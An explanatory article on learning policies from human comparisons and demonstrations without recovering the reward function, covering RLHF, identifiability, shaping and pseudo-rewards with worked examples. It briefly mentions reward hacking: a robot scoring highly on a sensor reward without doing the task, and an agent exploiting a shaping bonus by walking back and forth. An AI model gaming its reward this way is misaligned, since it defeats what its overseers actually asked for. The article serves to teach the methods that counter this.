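# Learning Decisions from Human Feedback Without Recovering the Reward Function

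## Rewards, policies and human feedback

Methods for learning from human feedback infer what people want, or what a machine should do, from the choices people make. Economists use them to explain how workers pick jobs. Engineers use them to train robots and language models, usually because nobody can write the goal down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. If the robot is trained on a simple score computed from its sensors, it will often learn to earn a high score without doing what the person wanted.

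Most of this work assumes that people's choices reflect a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. People usually, but not always, choose the action with the higher number. Nobody observes these numbers, and few people want them for their own sake. They usually want to make a decision, such as which answer a chatbot should give, or to learn which of two treatment rules serves patients better and by how much. This raises the question of whether one can get from the choices to the decision without first recovering the numbers, and what is lost by doing so.

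### One prompt, several responses

The simplest case is a language model with a single prompt and a few possible responses. The prompt is the situation, or *state*, and the response is the action. A reward function r gives each response y a number r(y). A *policy* π gives each response a probability π(y), and the *value* of the policy is the reward it collects on average:

V(π) = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over the responses.

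Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have rewards 2, 1 and 0. A policy that picks each with equal probability has value 1. A policy that always picks A has value 2, so the two values differ by 1. If every reward rises by 5, the values become 6 and 7, which still differ by 1.

### Sequences of decisions

Many actions matter mainly for what they lead to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it. Turning the heater on at 65°F brings no immediate reward, but it leads to reward later, once the room has warmed.

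Two more ingredients describe this. The *transition law* p(s′|s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s; for the thermostat it is the physics of the room. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times its size, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The value of a policy from a starting state s is then

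V(s) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

where E stands for the average over everything that chance and the policy might bring. It also helps to have a name for the worth of a single action with its consequences included. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of a plus the discounted value of whatever follows.

Language-model training mostly does not use the full multi-step formulation. Lambert explains that the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, one reward covers the whole response, and practitioners usually do not discount rewards. The standard method therefore solves something close to the one-prompt case, averaged over many prompts. Conversations of several turns, and choices that people make over years, require the multi-step formulation.

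### Comparisons

In one common kind of feedback, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that tests on synthetic tasks suggested comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

To connect comparisons with rewards one needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how rewards turn into choice probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

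P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

The probability depends only on the difference in reward. It is one half when the difference is zero and rises towards 1 along the S-shaped logistic curve as the difference grows. This curve is the model's *link function*, which turns a reward difference into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

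In the example, A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, and A beats C with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. Adding 5 to every reward gives the responses 7, 6 and 5 but leaves both probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of rewards. Practitioners therefore choose the added constant by convention. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted their fitted rewards so that responses written by their human labellers scored zero on average.

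Doubling the rewards from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 does change the probabilities. A then beats B with probability 0.881 and C with probability 0.982. The comparisons therefore carry information about scale, but only because the model fixes in advance how noisy people are. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an extended version in which each annotator has a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward difference. An annotator with reliability one half who judges rewards of 4, 2 and 0 has the same choice probabilities as an annotator with reliability one who judges rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

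Real comparisons are noisy. The trained labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time on two of their tasks, where guessing would give 25%. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people share one reward function and disagree only when responses are similar in worth. Both assumptions are doubtful. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between annotators can bias the fitted reward.

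### Observed choices

The other kind of feedback consists of records of what people did, either for their own purposes or to show how a task should be done. Researchers call these records observed choices or *demonstrations*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. Each record contains a state, the action taken and the next state, but no reward.

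The standard choice model here is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its action value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summed over the available actions a′.

When there is a single prompt and no later step, Q equals the reward. Someone who chooses freely among A, B and C then picks them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The rule agrees with Bradley-Terry, since A accounts for 73.1% of the times this person picks either A or B.

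The two kinds of feedback differ somewhat when decisions are made in sequence. A physician may order a test often because of what it makes possible later, so the frequency of the choice reflects Q, not the reward of the test alone. To derive one from the other, an analyst needs the transition law, the discount factor and a further assumption.

Economists and computer scientists explain the randomness in the softmax rule differently. Economists suppose that each person's preferences are subject to shocks that an outsider cannot see. Computer scientists suppose that the person gains something from varying their actions. Kang proves that both accounts imply the same choice probabilities in every state when their scales are matched, so we cannot tell from choice data which is right.

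Methods also differ in how they use demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast *imitation learning*, which copies the observed policy without trying to explain it, with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain it. Imitation is the simplest example of getting a policy without a reward function, but even a perfect copy can be suboptimal. A perfect copy of the person above gives C 9% of the time and has value 1.58, while always giving A has value 2.

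Comparing behaviors takes less skill than demonstrating them. A person can tell which of two backflips looks better without being able to do one. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly for this reason, because some of the bodies they wanted to control had many joints and nonhuman shapes, which made them very hard for a person to operate.

### The two-stage method

The best-known way to use comparisons fits a reward first and a policy afterwards. In its modern form it has three steps:

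1. Collect comparisons between responses, usually ones that the current model has produced.
2. Fit a *reward model*, typically a neural network, by choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, so that it earns a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, the policy from which training started.

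Steps 2 and 3 are the two stages that give the approach its name. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks, building on earlier work on much smaller problems. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The learning systems needed far more experience, thousands of hours in some cases, which was too much for a person to score. The reward model scored it instead, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Saving human time was therefore a large part of the original case for fitting a reward.

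The 2017 method had no penalty of the kind in step 3. Ziegler and colleagues added one when they applied the method to language models, where the starting policy already writes fluent text and there is something to lose. They replaced the reward with

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average the penalty equals β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they coincide. It keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model had its training, and it helps to keep the text coherent and on topic.

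The penalty can change which policy is best. With the same three responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, always giving A earns a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 1.10, for a net score of 0.90. Keeping the reference policy earns 1 with no penalty. The best policy gives the three responses probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, for a net score of 1.31. With β = 0.1, the net score for always giving A rises to 1.89, and the best policy is close to that.

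The method became famous through InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI. They used both kinds of feedback, with about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for comparisons. Their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Demonstrations alone produced part of the gain, and training on comparisons added more. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons, but it does not show that they must be turned into a reward model, because the experiment tested no other way of learning from them. Alternatives came later, including direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons in a single stage.

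### Three questions to keep apart

The *target* is what one ultimately wants, which may be a policy, a ranking of policies, or the difference in value between two policies. Three questions about the target are easy to confuse.

- Does the feedback determine the target at all?
- Must one estimate a reward in order to get it?
- Does estimating a reward help in practice?

Identification is the question of whether feedback would determine a target given unlimited data. Reward functions are *compatible* if they would have produced the same feedback, and a target is *identified* if it takes the same value under all of them. With comparisons among A, B and C, for example, the rewards 2, 1, 0 and the rewards 7, 6, 5 are compatible. The value of always giving A is not identified, because it is 2 under the first and 7 under the second. Its advantage over the even policy is identified, because it is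 1 under every compatible reward. More rewards are compatible with observed choices in sequences, because Rawat and Rust show that a whole family of rewards, related by an operation known as shaping, leads to identical behaviour. Many quantities may still be identified even when the reward is not. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that the observed policy is enough to identify any quantity that is the same across all compatible rewards.

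Policies can sometimes be compared without recovering the hidden rewards. The person who picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has log probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. These differ from the hidden rewards but have the same gaps, so they give the correct advantage of A over the even policy, which is 1. Estimating them requires only a count of how often the person chose each response. For sequences, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that differences in value between policies can also be computed correctly this way, provided that the transition law and the discount factor do not change.

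Whether a reward model helps depends on *estimation*, meaning how close one can get with the available data. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and the true preference rate is 0.731. The observed rate will typically fall between 0.69 and 0.78 by chance, which corresponds to a reward gap between about 0.8 and 1.2. A million comparisons would shrink that range almost to a point, but they still could not distinguish rewards of 2, 1, 0 from rewards of 7, 6, 5, because the gaps are the same. This is a failure of identification, which more data can't fix, rather than an estimation error.

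When data are limited, the choice of method matters even if several methods would reach the same target with enough data. A reward model that is unnecessary in principle can still make better use of a few thousand comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that an explicit reward model can work better when data are scarce or the assumed model may be wrong, and that direct preference optimisation is most attractive when the class of policies is rich enough to capture the preferences.

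## The argument that the reward is only a means

If a reward function matters only because it leads to a decision, estimating it may be a waste of effort. The argument for skipping it has four steps:

1. What people use in the end is a decision, such as a policy or a choice between two policies.
2. Many reward functions lead to the same decision.
3. Data and model capacity that go into telling those rewards apart go to waste, and errors in the reward can spoil the decision.
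4. One should therefore learn the decision directly from the feedback.

If the task is only to pick the best of the responses A, B and C, whose rewards are again 2, 1 and 0, then rewards of 2, 1.9 and −50 would lead to the same pick. Collecting thousands of comparisons to measure the gap between B and C would therefore do little to help an analyst choose A.

Errors in the reward can do more harm than this. Suppose that four responses of one, two, three and four sentences have rewards 0, 3, 0 and 0.5, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The best-fitting line falls from 1.10 for one sentence to 0.65 for four, because the two-sentence response has such a high reward. A policy that maximises this line gives the one-sentence response, which is worth 0. A rising line would fit worse, but the policy would then give the four-sentence response, which is worth 0.5. More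 data would not help, because no straight line fits better.

### Vapnik's principle

Vapnik (1999) gives the best-known general form of the advice in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*. He writes that when information is limited, one should "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step".

Vapnik was thinking of the statistical problem of sorting objects into two classes. The classical method first estimated each class's probability density, which describes how likely every possible set of measurements is, and then worked out the boundary between the classes. One can use the densities to answer many other questions, but estimating them well takes many observations, often far more than are needed to find the boundary alone.

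Vapnik's example has two classes that each follow a normal distribution. Describing each class requires the average of every measurement and a covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together. With 256 measurements, this comes to 66,304 numbers for the two classes. The curved boundary between them has about half as many coefficients, and a straight boundary has only 256. The formula for the curved boundary also inverts the covariance matrices, which can turn small errors into large ones. Vapnik reports that this boundary seldom succeeds in practice when there are many measurements, and that people usually prefer a straight one even when they know the best boundary is curved.

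In learning from feedback, the reward function corresponds to the densities and the policy to the boundary. Vapnik calls his principle obvious but hard to follow, and presents it as advice, without proof.

### Marschak's maxim

Economists arrived at similar advice because of a different problem. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) traces this advice to a 1953 paper by Jacob Marschak. Economists at the time were beginning to estimate *structural models*, which fully specify people's preferences and constraints. Such models can answer many questions, but the estimates often depend heavily on the assumptions. Heckman mentions that estimates of how taxes and wages affect work were sometimes absurd.

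Marschak noticed that many policy questions depend only on certain combinations of a model's parameters. One can often identify these combinations under weaker assumptions than the individual parameters require. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim and describes it as Occam's razor applied to policy evaluation.

Suppose a government is considering a slightly larger subsidy for college. This would change the decisions only of people who are almost indifferent about going, so the government mainly needs to know how much they would gain on average. Heckman sets out a way to estimate that gain directly, without a full model of earnings with and without a degree, the cost of attending, and everything unobserved that affects them.

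Marschak was concerned with identification, rather than with estimation from scarce data as Vapnik was. With human feedback, the difference in value between two policies is the kind of combination of rewards Marschak had in mind, because comparisons can identify it without identifying the rewards themselves.

### Information in a reward model

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider another argument against the detour, which comes from information theory. The *data-processing inequality* applies whenever someone computes a quantity Z from data Y alone. Z then cannot carry more information about an unknown X than Y does:

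I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be people's true preferences, Y their feedback and Z the reward model. Fitting the reward model can lose information about the preferences but cannot add any. Generating new responses and scoring them with the reward model adds none either.

Fitting a reward function to people's preferences can lose information. Suppose people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No reward function can produce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, and the preferences between them are lost.

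The inequality is correct, but it does not show that direct methods are better. A directly fitted policy is also computed from the feedback, so the same limit applies to it. The inequality also does not measure how easy information is to use. A sorted telephone directory contains the same names and numbers as a shuffled one, but it is much quicker to search. Reward models also usually start from a pre-trained language model, so they draw on information beyond the feedback.

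Swamy and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, fitting a reward and then optimising a policy, with a bonus for varied responses, gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. They assume exact optimisation and matching model classes, meaning that the reward model can express exactly the rewards that can be read off some policy. They wrote the paper largely to explain why the two-stage method often does better in practice.

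The result also means that removing the reward model does not by itself prevent the error with the four responses. If a policy's log probabilities must follow a straight line in length, fitting it directly to equal numbers of comparisons of every pair also produces a falling line, so the policy favours the one-sentence response. Doing better requires judging the available decisions by their consequences. Here one could ask people to compare the one-sentence response with the four-sentence response, and they would prefer the longer one 62% of the time.

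### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an early proof that a learner can do well without finding the true reward. They wanted machines to learn tasks such as driving from demonstrations. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

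They assumed that the reward in a state s is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each feature in φ(s) lies between 0 and 1 and records something like being in the middle lane or having just hit another car. The weights w are unknown, but their sizes add up to at most 1. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. This vector does not depend on the weights, so one can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by watching the expert drive, without knowing what the expert cares about.

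Now suppose that a learned policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's. For any allowed weights,

|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a vector. The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The second holds because a weight vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 has length at most 1.

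Suppose the expert collects 7.0 units of middle-lane driving and 0.1 of collisions, while the learned policy collects 6.8 and 0.1. The distance between these two sets of totals is 0.2. If only the middle lane matters, with a weight of 1, the policies' values differ by 0.2. If the weights are 0.5 for the lane and −0.5 for collisions, the values are 3.45 and 3.35, a difference of 0.1. No allowed weights can make the difference larger than 0.2, so it does not matter which weights are true.

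Abbeel and Ng's algorithm still uses rewards as a tool. In each round it chooses reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε or below, at which point a random mixture of the policies comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. This guarantee holds even if the chosen weights are wrong. The method therefore supports the claim that one need not recover the true reward, but not the stronger claim that one should avoid rewards.

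The number of demonstrations the method needs depends on the number of features, not on the number of states. To come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough.

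The guarantee weakens when the features leave out something the reward depends on. If the expert avoids pedestrians but no feature records them, a policy can match every feature and still hit someone. Abbeel and Ng show that the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. Matching an expert's features also reproduces the expert's weaknesses, as plain imitation does.

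### When many rewards do not agree

Feedback is enough to determine a decision only if all the rewards compatible with it, not just many of them, lead to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) agree in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that finding a unique reward is often unnecessary, and they work out which kinds of feedback are enough for which decisions.

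Suppose people compare responses A and B but never response C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit their answers exactly as well as rewards of 2, 1 and 3, but the best response is A in the first case and C in the second. A direct method cannot solve this problem, because the feedback contains no information about C.

The result may also be needed for more than the original decision. Heckman separates three tasks: evaluating a policy someone has already tried, applying the result to a new setting, and forecasting the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Marschak's shortcut works for the last two only if the chosen combination of parameters stays the same when the policy or the setting changes. The average gain among people who are undecided about college today may be of little use for predicting the effects of a subsidy so large that it attracts quite different people.

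### Estimating more than the decision needs

*Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) shows that a method can estimate more than the decision requires without doing worse, although Vapnik's principle suggests otherwise.

A *plug-in classifier* resembles the two-stage method. For each case x, it estimates η(x), the probability that the correct label is 1 rather than 0, and predicts 1 if the estimate is at least one half. A direct classifier skips this estimate and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Earlier results seemed to favour direct classifiers. With n examples, the gap between their error and the lowest possible error shrank at least as fast as 1/√n, while the known rates for plug-in classifiers were always slower.

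Those results did not account for how much estimation error the final decision can tolerate. If the true probability is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.6, the estimate is badly wrong but the decision is right. If the true probability is 0.52 and the estimate is 0.48, the decision is wrong, but it raises the chance of a mistake only from 0.48 to 0.52. An estimation error matters only when it moves the estimate across one half, and it then raises the chance of a mistake by at most twice the size of the error.

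Plug-in classifiers can therefore learn quickly when few cases lie close to one half. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that the share of cases within a distance t of one half, leaving out exact ties, is at most a constant times t^α. A larger α means fewer close calls. They also assume that η varies smoothly, to a degree β, and that the d measurements cover their range without very thin or very dense patches. The excess error then shrinks at least as fast as

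n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

With two measurements and β = 2, the exponent is −1/3 when α = 0 and −2/3 when α = 1. A thousand times more data therefore cuts the bound by a factor of 10 when α = 0 and 100 when α = 1, compared with about 32 at the 1/√n rate. If no cases lie within some fixed distance of one half, apart from exact ties, the excess error of a suitable plug-in classifier falls exponentially.

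Audibert and Tsybakov show that estimating an intermediate quantity does not always slow learning down, but they do not prove that plug-in methods are better. The earlier comparison assumed smooth probabilities for plug-in classifiers and simple boundaries for direct ones, and they argue that these assumptions matter more than the type of procedure. Rates faster than 1/n also require very particular distributions. Their theorems concern classification, so they do not directly cover reward models or sequences of decisions.

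### Rewards that are simpler than policies

The argument also depends on the reward being harder to learn than the decisions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took the opposite view in their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The reward in their own grid is a good example of a succinct one. They divided the grid's 16,384 cells into 64 square regions and gave each region a one in ten chance of carrying a reward, so typically about six did. A few positions and numbers therefore describe the whole reward, while the policy must specify a direction for every cell. If the transition law is known, learning the reward may be the smaller problem, and Vapnik's advice would then favour the two-stage method.

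A reward function is not always simpler than a policy. The thermostat's rule of turning the heater on below 70°F is about as short as its reward. Swamy and colleagues note that in language-model training, the reward model is commonly at least as complex as the policy, so parameter count alone cannot justify using a reward model. A separate claim is that rewards are transferable. When the environment changes, the old policy may no longer work, but the reward function can help to find a new policy.

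The first two steps of the argument therefore do not fully support its conclusion. If all the compatible rewards lead to the same decision, nobody needs to know which one is true, but a method may still estimate one of them to reach that decision. This can be sensible when the reward is easier to learn than the policy and errors in the estimated reward rarely change the decision.

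## What feedback settles when it does not settle the reward

Feedback identifies a target exactly when the target is the same under every reward compatible with that feedback. There are usually infinitely many such rewards, so nobody can check them one at a time. It is more practical to start from the true reward and work out which changes to it would leave the feedback unchanged. If none of those changes affects the target, the feedback identifies it.

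### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test for any kind of feedback and any target. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce with unlimited sampling, and let g(R) be the target, such as the best policy under R. If the true reward is R*, a sensible learner ends up with some reward R′ that fits the data, so that f(R′) = f(R*). The data are sufficient if, for all such rewards,

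f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

The *ambiguity* of the data is the set of changes to the reward that we cannot detect from the data. The *ambiguity tolerance* of a use is the set of changes to the reward that do not affect the target. Feedback is sufficient for that use when the tolerance includes every change in the ambiguity.

Bradley-Terry comparisons among A, B and C determine the rewards up to a constant added to all three. This is more than enough to choose the best response, which stays the same under that shift and under many other changes to the rewards. It is not enough to find the absolute value of always giving A, which changes whenever A's reward does.

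Two kinds of feedback can be compared in the same way. If the second kind misses every change that the first misses, the first is at least as informative. Often neither is more informative than the other. For example, comparisons of A with B give no information about C, while comparisons of B with C give none about A. Skalse and colleagues prove that in such cases the two kinds together always narrow down the reward further than either does alone. With both sets of comparisons, only the common constant remains unknown.

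Processing feedback data cannot make it less ambiguous, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. For example, an analyst who keeps only the usual winner of each pair, and not how often it won, cannot settle any question that the full counts left open.

### Shaping

With a single prompt, the only change that comparisons miss is an added constant. In a sequence of decisions, part of the reward can also move from one step to another without affecting what people choose. Let c be any bounded function that gives a number, or *potential*, to each state. *Shaping* replaces the reward r with

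r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)],

where E averages over the states s′ that may follow action a. The person receives c(s) in the present state and pays the discounted average of what the next state will add. One step later, the next state's potential arrives and cancels that payment on average.

To see what this does to a policy's value, add up the extra terms from the starting state s₀ onwards:

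E[c(s₀) − γc(s₁) + γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂) + γ²c(s₂) − …] = c(s₀).

After T steps, the only leftover besides c(s₀) is −γᵀE[c(s_T)]. This shrinks to nothing as T grows, because γ is below 1 and c is bounded. So for every policy π,

V′(π) = V(π) + c(s₀).

If c(s₀) is 3, the value of every policy rises by 3, so the policies keep the same order and the same differences in value. When the starting state varies, the shift is the average of c over the starting states, which does not depend on the policy either.

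If the process can end, c must be 0 in the state where it ends, because otherwise the leftover term would depend on how soon a policy got there. When the process ends after a single response to a prompt, c(s′) is 0, so shaping only adds a constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every policy runs forever, but if a policy can end the process early, the extra reward favors policies that take longer to end it.

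Engineers originally used shaping to give learning systems hints. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a door, and its designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the door. The robot can then collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth. Potential-based shaping prevents this. If the potential is minus the number of steps left and the discount factor γ is 0.99, moving from five steps away to four earns 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04, and moving back earns 4 − 0.99 × 5 = −0.95. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

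*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward may lead to a suboptimal policy, apart from shaping and multiplying every reward by the same positive number. In a known environment, many other changes can be harmless, and which ones are depends on the target.

### Observed choices leave only shaping open

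Suppose now that the feedback consists of observed choices, and that the people who make them are *soft-optimal*. This means that they follow the softmax rule and take into account that they will go on following it. Their action values are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[W(s′)], with W(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over the available actions a′. W(s) is the *soft value* of the state. It is higher than the value of the best single action, because it includes what the person gains from having a choice. Two actions worth 1 each, for example, give a soft value of 1 + log 2, or 1.69.

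The softmax rule divides exp(Q(s, a)) by the sum of all such terms, which is exp(W(s)). The probability of an action is therefore exp(Q(s, a) − W(s)). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) − W(s) + γ E[W(s′)].

The right-hand side is the true reward after shaping with c(s) = −W(s). The logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is therefore one of the compatible rewards, even though computing it doesn't require knowing the true reward.

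This equation also shows how large the family of compatible rewards is. Suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same choices, with soft values W₁ and W₂. The equation holds for both of them with the same left-hand side, so subtracting one version from the other gives

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = [W₁(s) − W₂(s)] − γ E[W₁(s′) − W₂(s′)].

The two rewards therefore differ only by shaping. Conversely, shaping adds the same amount, c(s), to the value of every action in state s, which does not change the softmax choice probabilities. Choices by soft-optimal people therefore determine the reward up to shaping, as long as the reward depends only on the state and the action.

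### Value differences from choice probabilities

Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus combine these facts in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Their theorem states that for any two policies π₁ and π₂,

V_log π(π₁) − V_log π(π₂) = V_r(π₁) − V_r(π₂),

where the subscript shows which reward function is in use and π is the policy that people were observed to follow. The proof needs only the shaping result. Replacing r with log π lowers the value of every policy by the average soft value of the starting states, and this amount cancels in the difference.

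A *pseudo-reward* gives the right answer for some targets without being the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a second way to check that log π is compatible with the choices. If log π were the reward, the terms exp(log π(a|s)) would sum to 1 in every state, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the soft value would be 0 everywhere. The action values would then equal log π, and the softmax rule would return exactly the choices people made. In practice, an analyst can estimate log π by training an ordinary classifier to predict people's actions and taking the logarithm of its probabilities.

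The pseudo-reward comes entirely from people's behaviour, yet it can show that another policy is better than theirs. The person who chooses freely among A, B and C earns −0.83 on average under the pseudo-reward, while a policy that always picks A earns −0.41. The difference is 0.42, the same as the difference between their true values of 1.58 and 2.

### An example with two steps

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between two actions, L and R. L gives a reward of 0 and leads to state x, which gives a reward of 4. R gives a reward of 1 and leads to state y, which gives a reward of 0. The process then ends. L is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and R is worth 1, so the person chooses L with probability 0.731.

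The pseudo-reward is log 0.731 = −0.313 for L and log 0.269 = −1.313 for R. Only one action is available in x and in y, so it has probability 1 and a pseudo-reward of 0. Always choosing L therefore has a value of −0.313 and always choosing R a value of −1.313, which gives the correct difference of 1.

The shaping uses the soft values of the states, which are log(e² + e¹) = 2.313 for the starting state, 4 for x, and 0 for y. It changes the true reward for L from 0 to 0 − 2.313 + 0.5 × 4 = −0.313, the true reward for R from 1 to 1 − 2.313 + 0 = −1.313, and the reward in x from 4 to 4 − 4 = 0.

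Many other rewards would lead to the same choices, including the following.

| Reward function | L | R | x | y | Value of L | Value of R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for x paid in advance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R, x and y all set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.313 | −1.313 | 0 | 0 | −0.313 | −1.313 | 1 |

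The pseudo-reward is a poor account of what the person wants. It suggests that they like L for its own sake and don't care about x, when they put up with L to reach x. This does not matter for comparing policies in this environment, but the four rewards would give different comparisons if R began to lead to x.

### When the more popular choice is worth less

Ranking actions by how often people choose them would have given the right order in the example with L and R, but it does not always do so. Suppose a person chooses between two restaurants, again with a discount factor of 0.5. One serves a single dish with a reward of 1. The other serves three dishes with a reward of 0.5 each. Going to either restaurant brings no reward in itself.

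If we count only rewards, the first restaurant is worth 0.5 and the second 0.25. But the second offers a choice, so the soft value of sitting down there is 0.5 + log 3 = 1.60, compared with 1 at the first. Discounting reduces these values to 0.80 and 0.50, and the person goes to the second restaurant 57% of the time.

The pseudo-reward corrects for this. Choosing the first restaurant has a pseudo-reward of log 0.426 = −0.854, and ordering its only dish adds 0. Choosing the second has a pseudo-reward of log 0.574 = −0.555. The person orders each of its dishes a third of the time, so ordering one adds log(1/3) = −1.099, or −0.549 after discounting, for a total of −1.104. The first restaurant's total is 0.25 higher, which is the true difference.

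This also shows how the theorem relates to an older result in economics. In 1993, as van der Laan and colleagues recount, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that choice probabilities determine the differences between the values of actions. Under the softmax rule,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Hotz and Miller used their result to estimate models of people's preferences without repeatedly solving the decision problem. For the two restaurants, the formula puts the second ahead by log(0.574/0.426) = 0.30. This is the correct difference in Q, which assumes that the person will keep choosing as before and includes what they gain from the choice. The newer theorem compares whole policies, including ones nobody has followed, and counts only the rewards.

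An analyst should choose between the two numbers according to who will choose the dish. On the economists' account of randomness, a person who orders for themselves can take advantage of shocks, such as what they feel like eating that day, so the longer menu is worth something to them. The theorem's values apply to a fixed rule that orders on the person's behalf and can't take advantage of those shocks.

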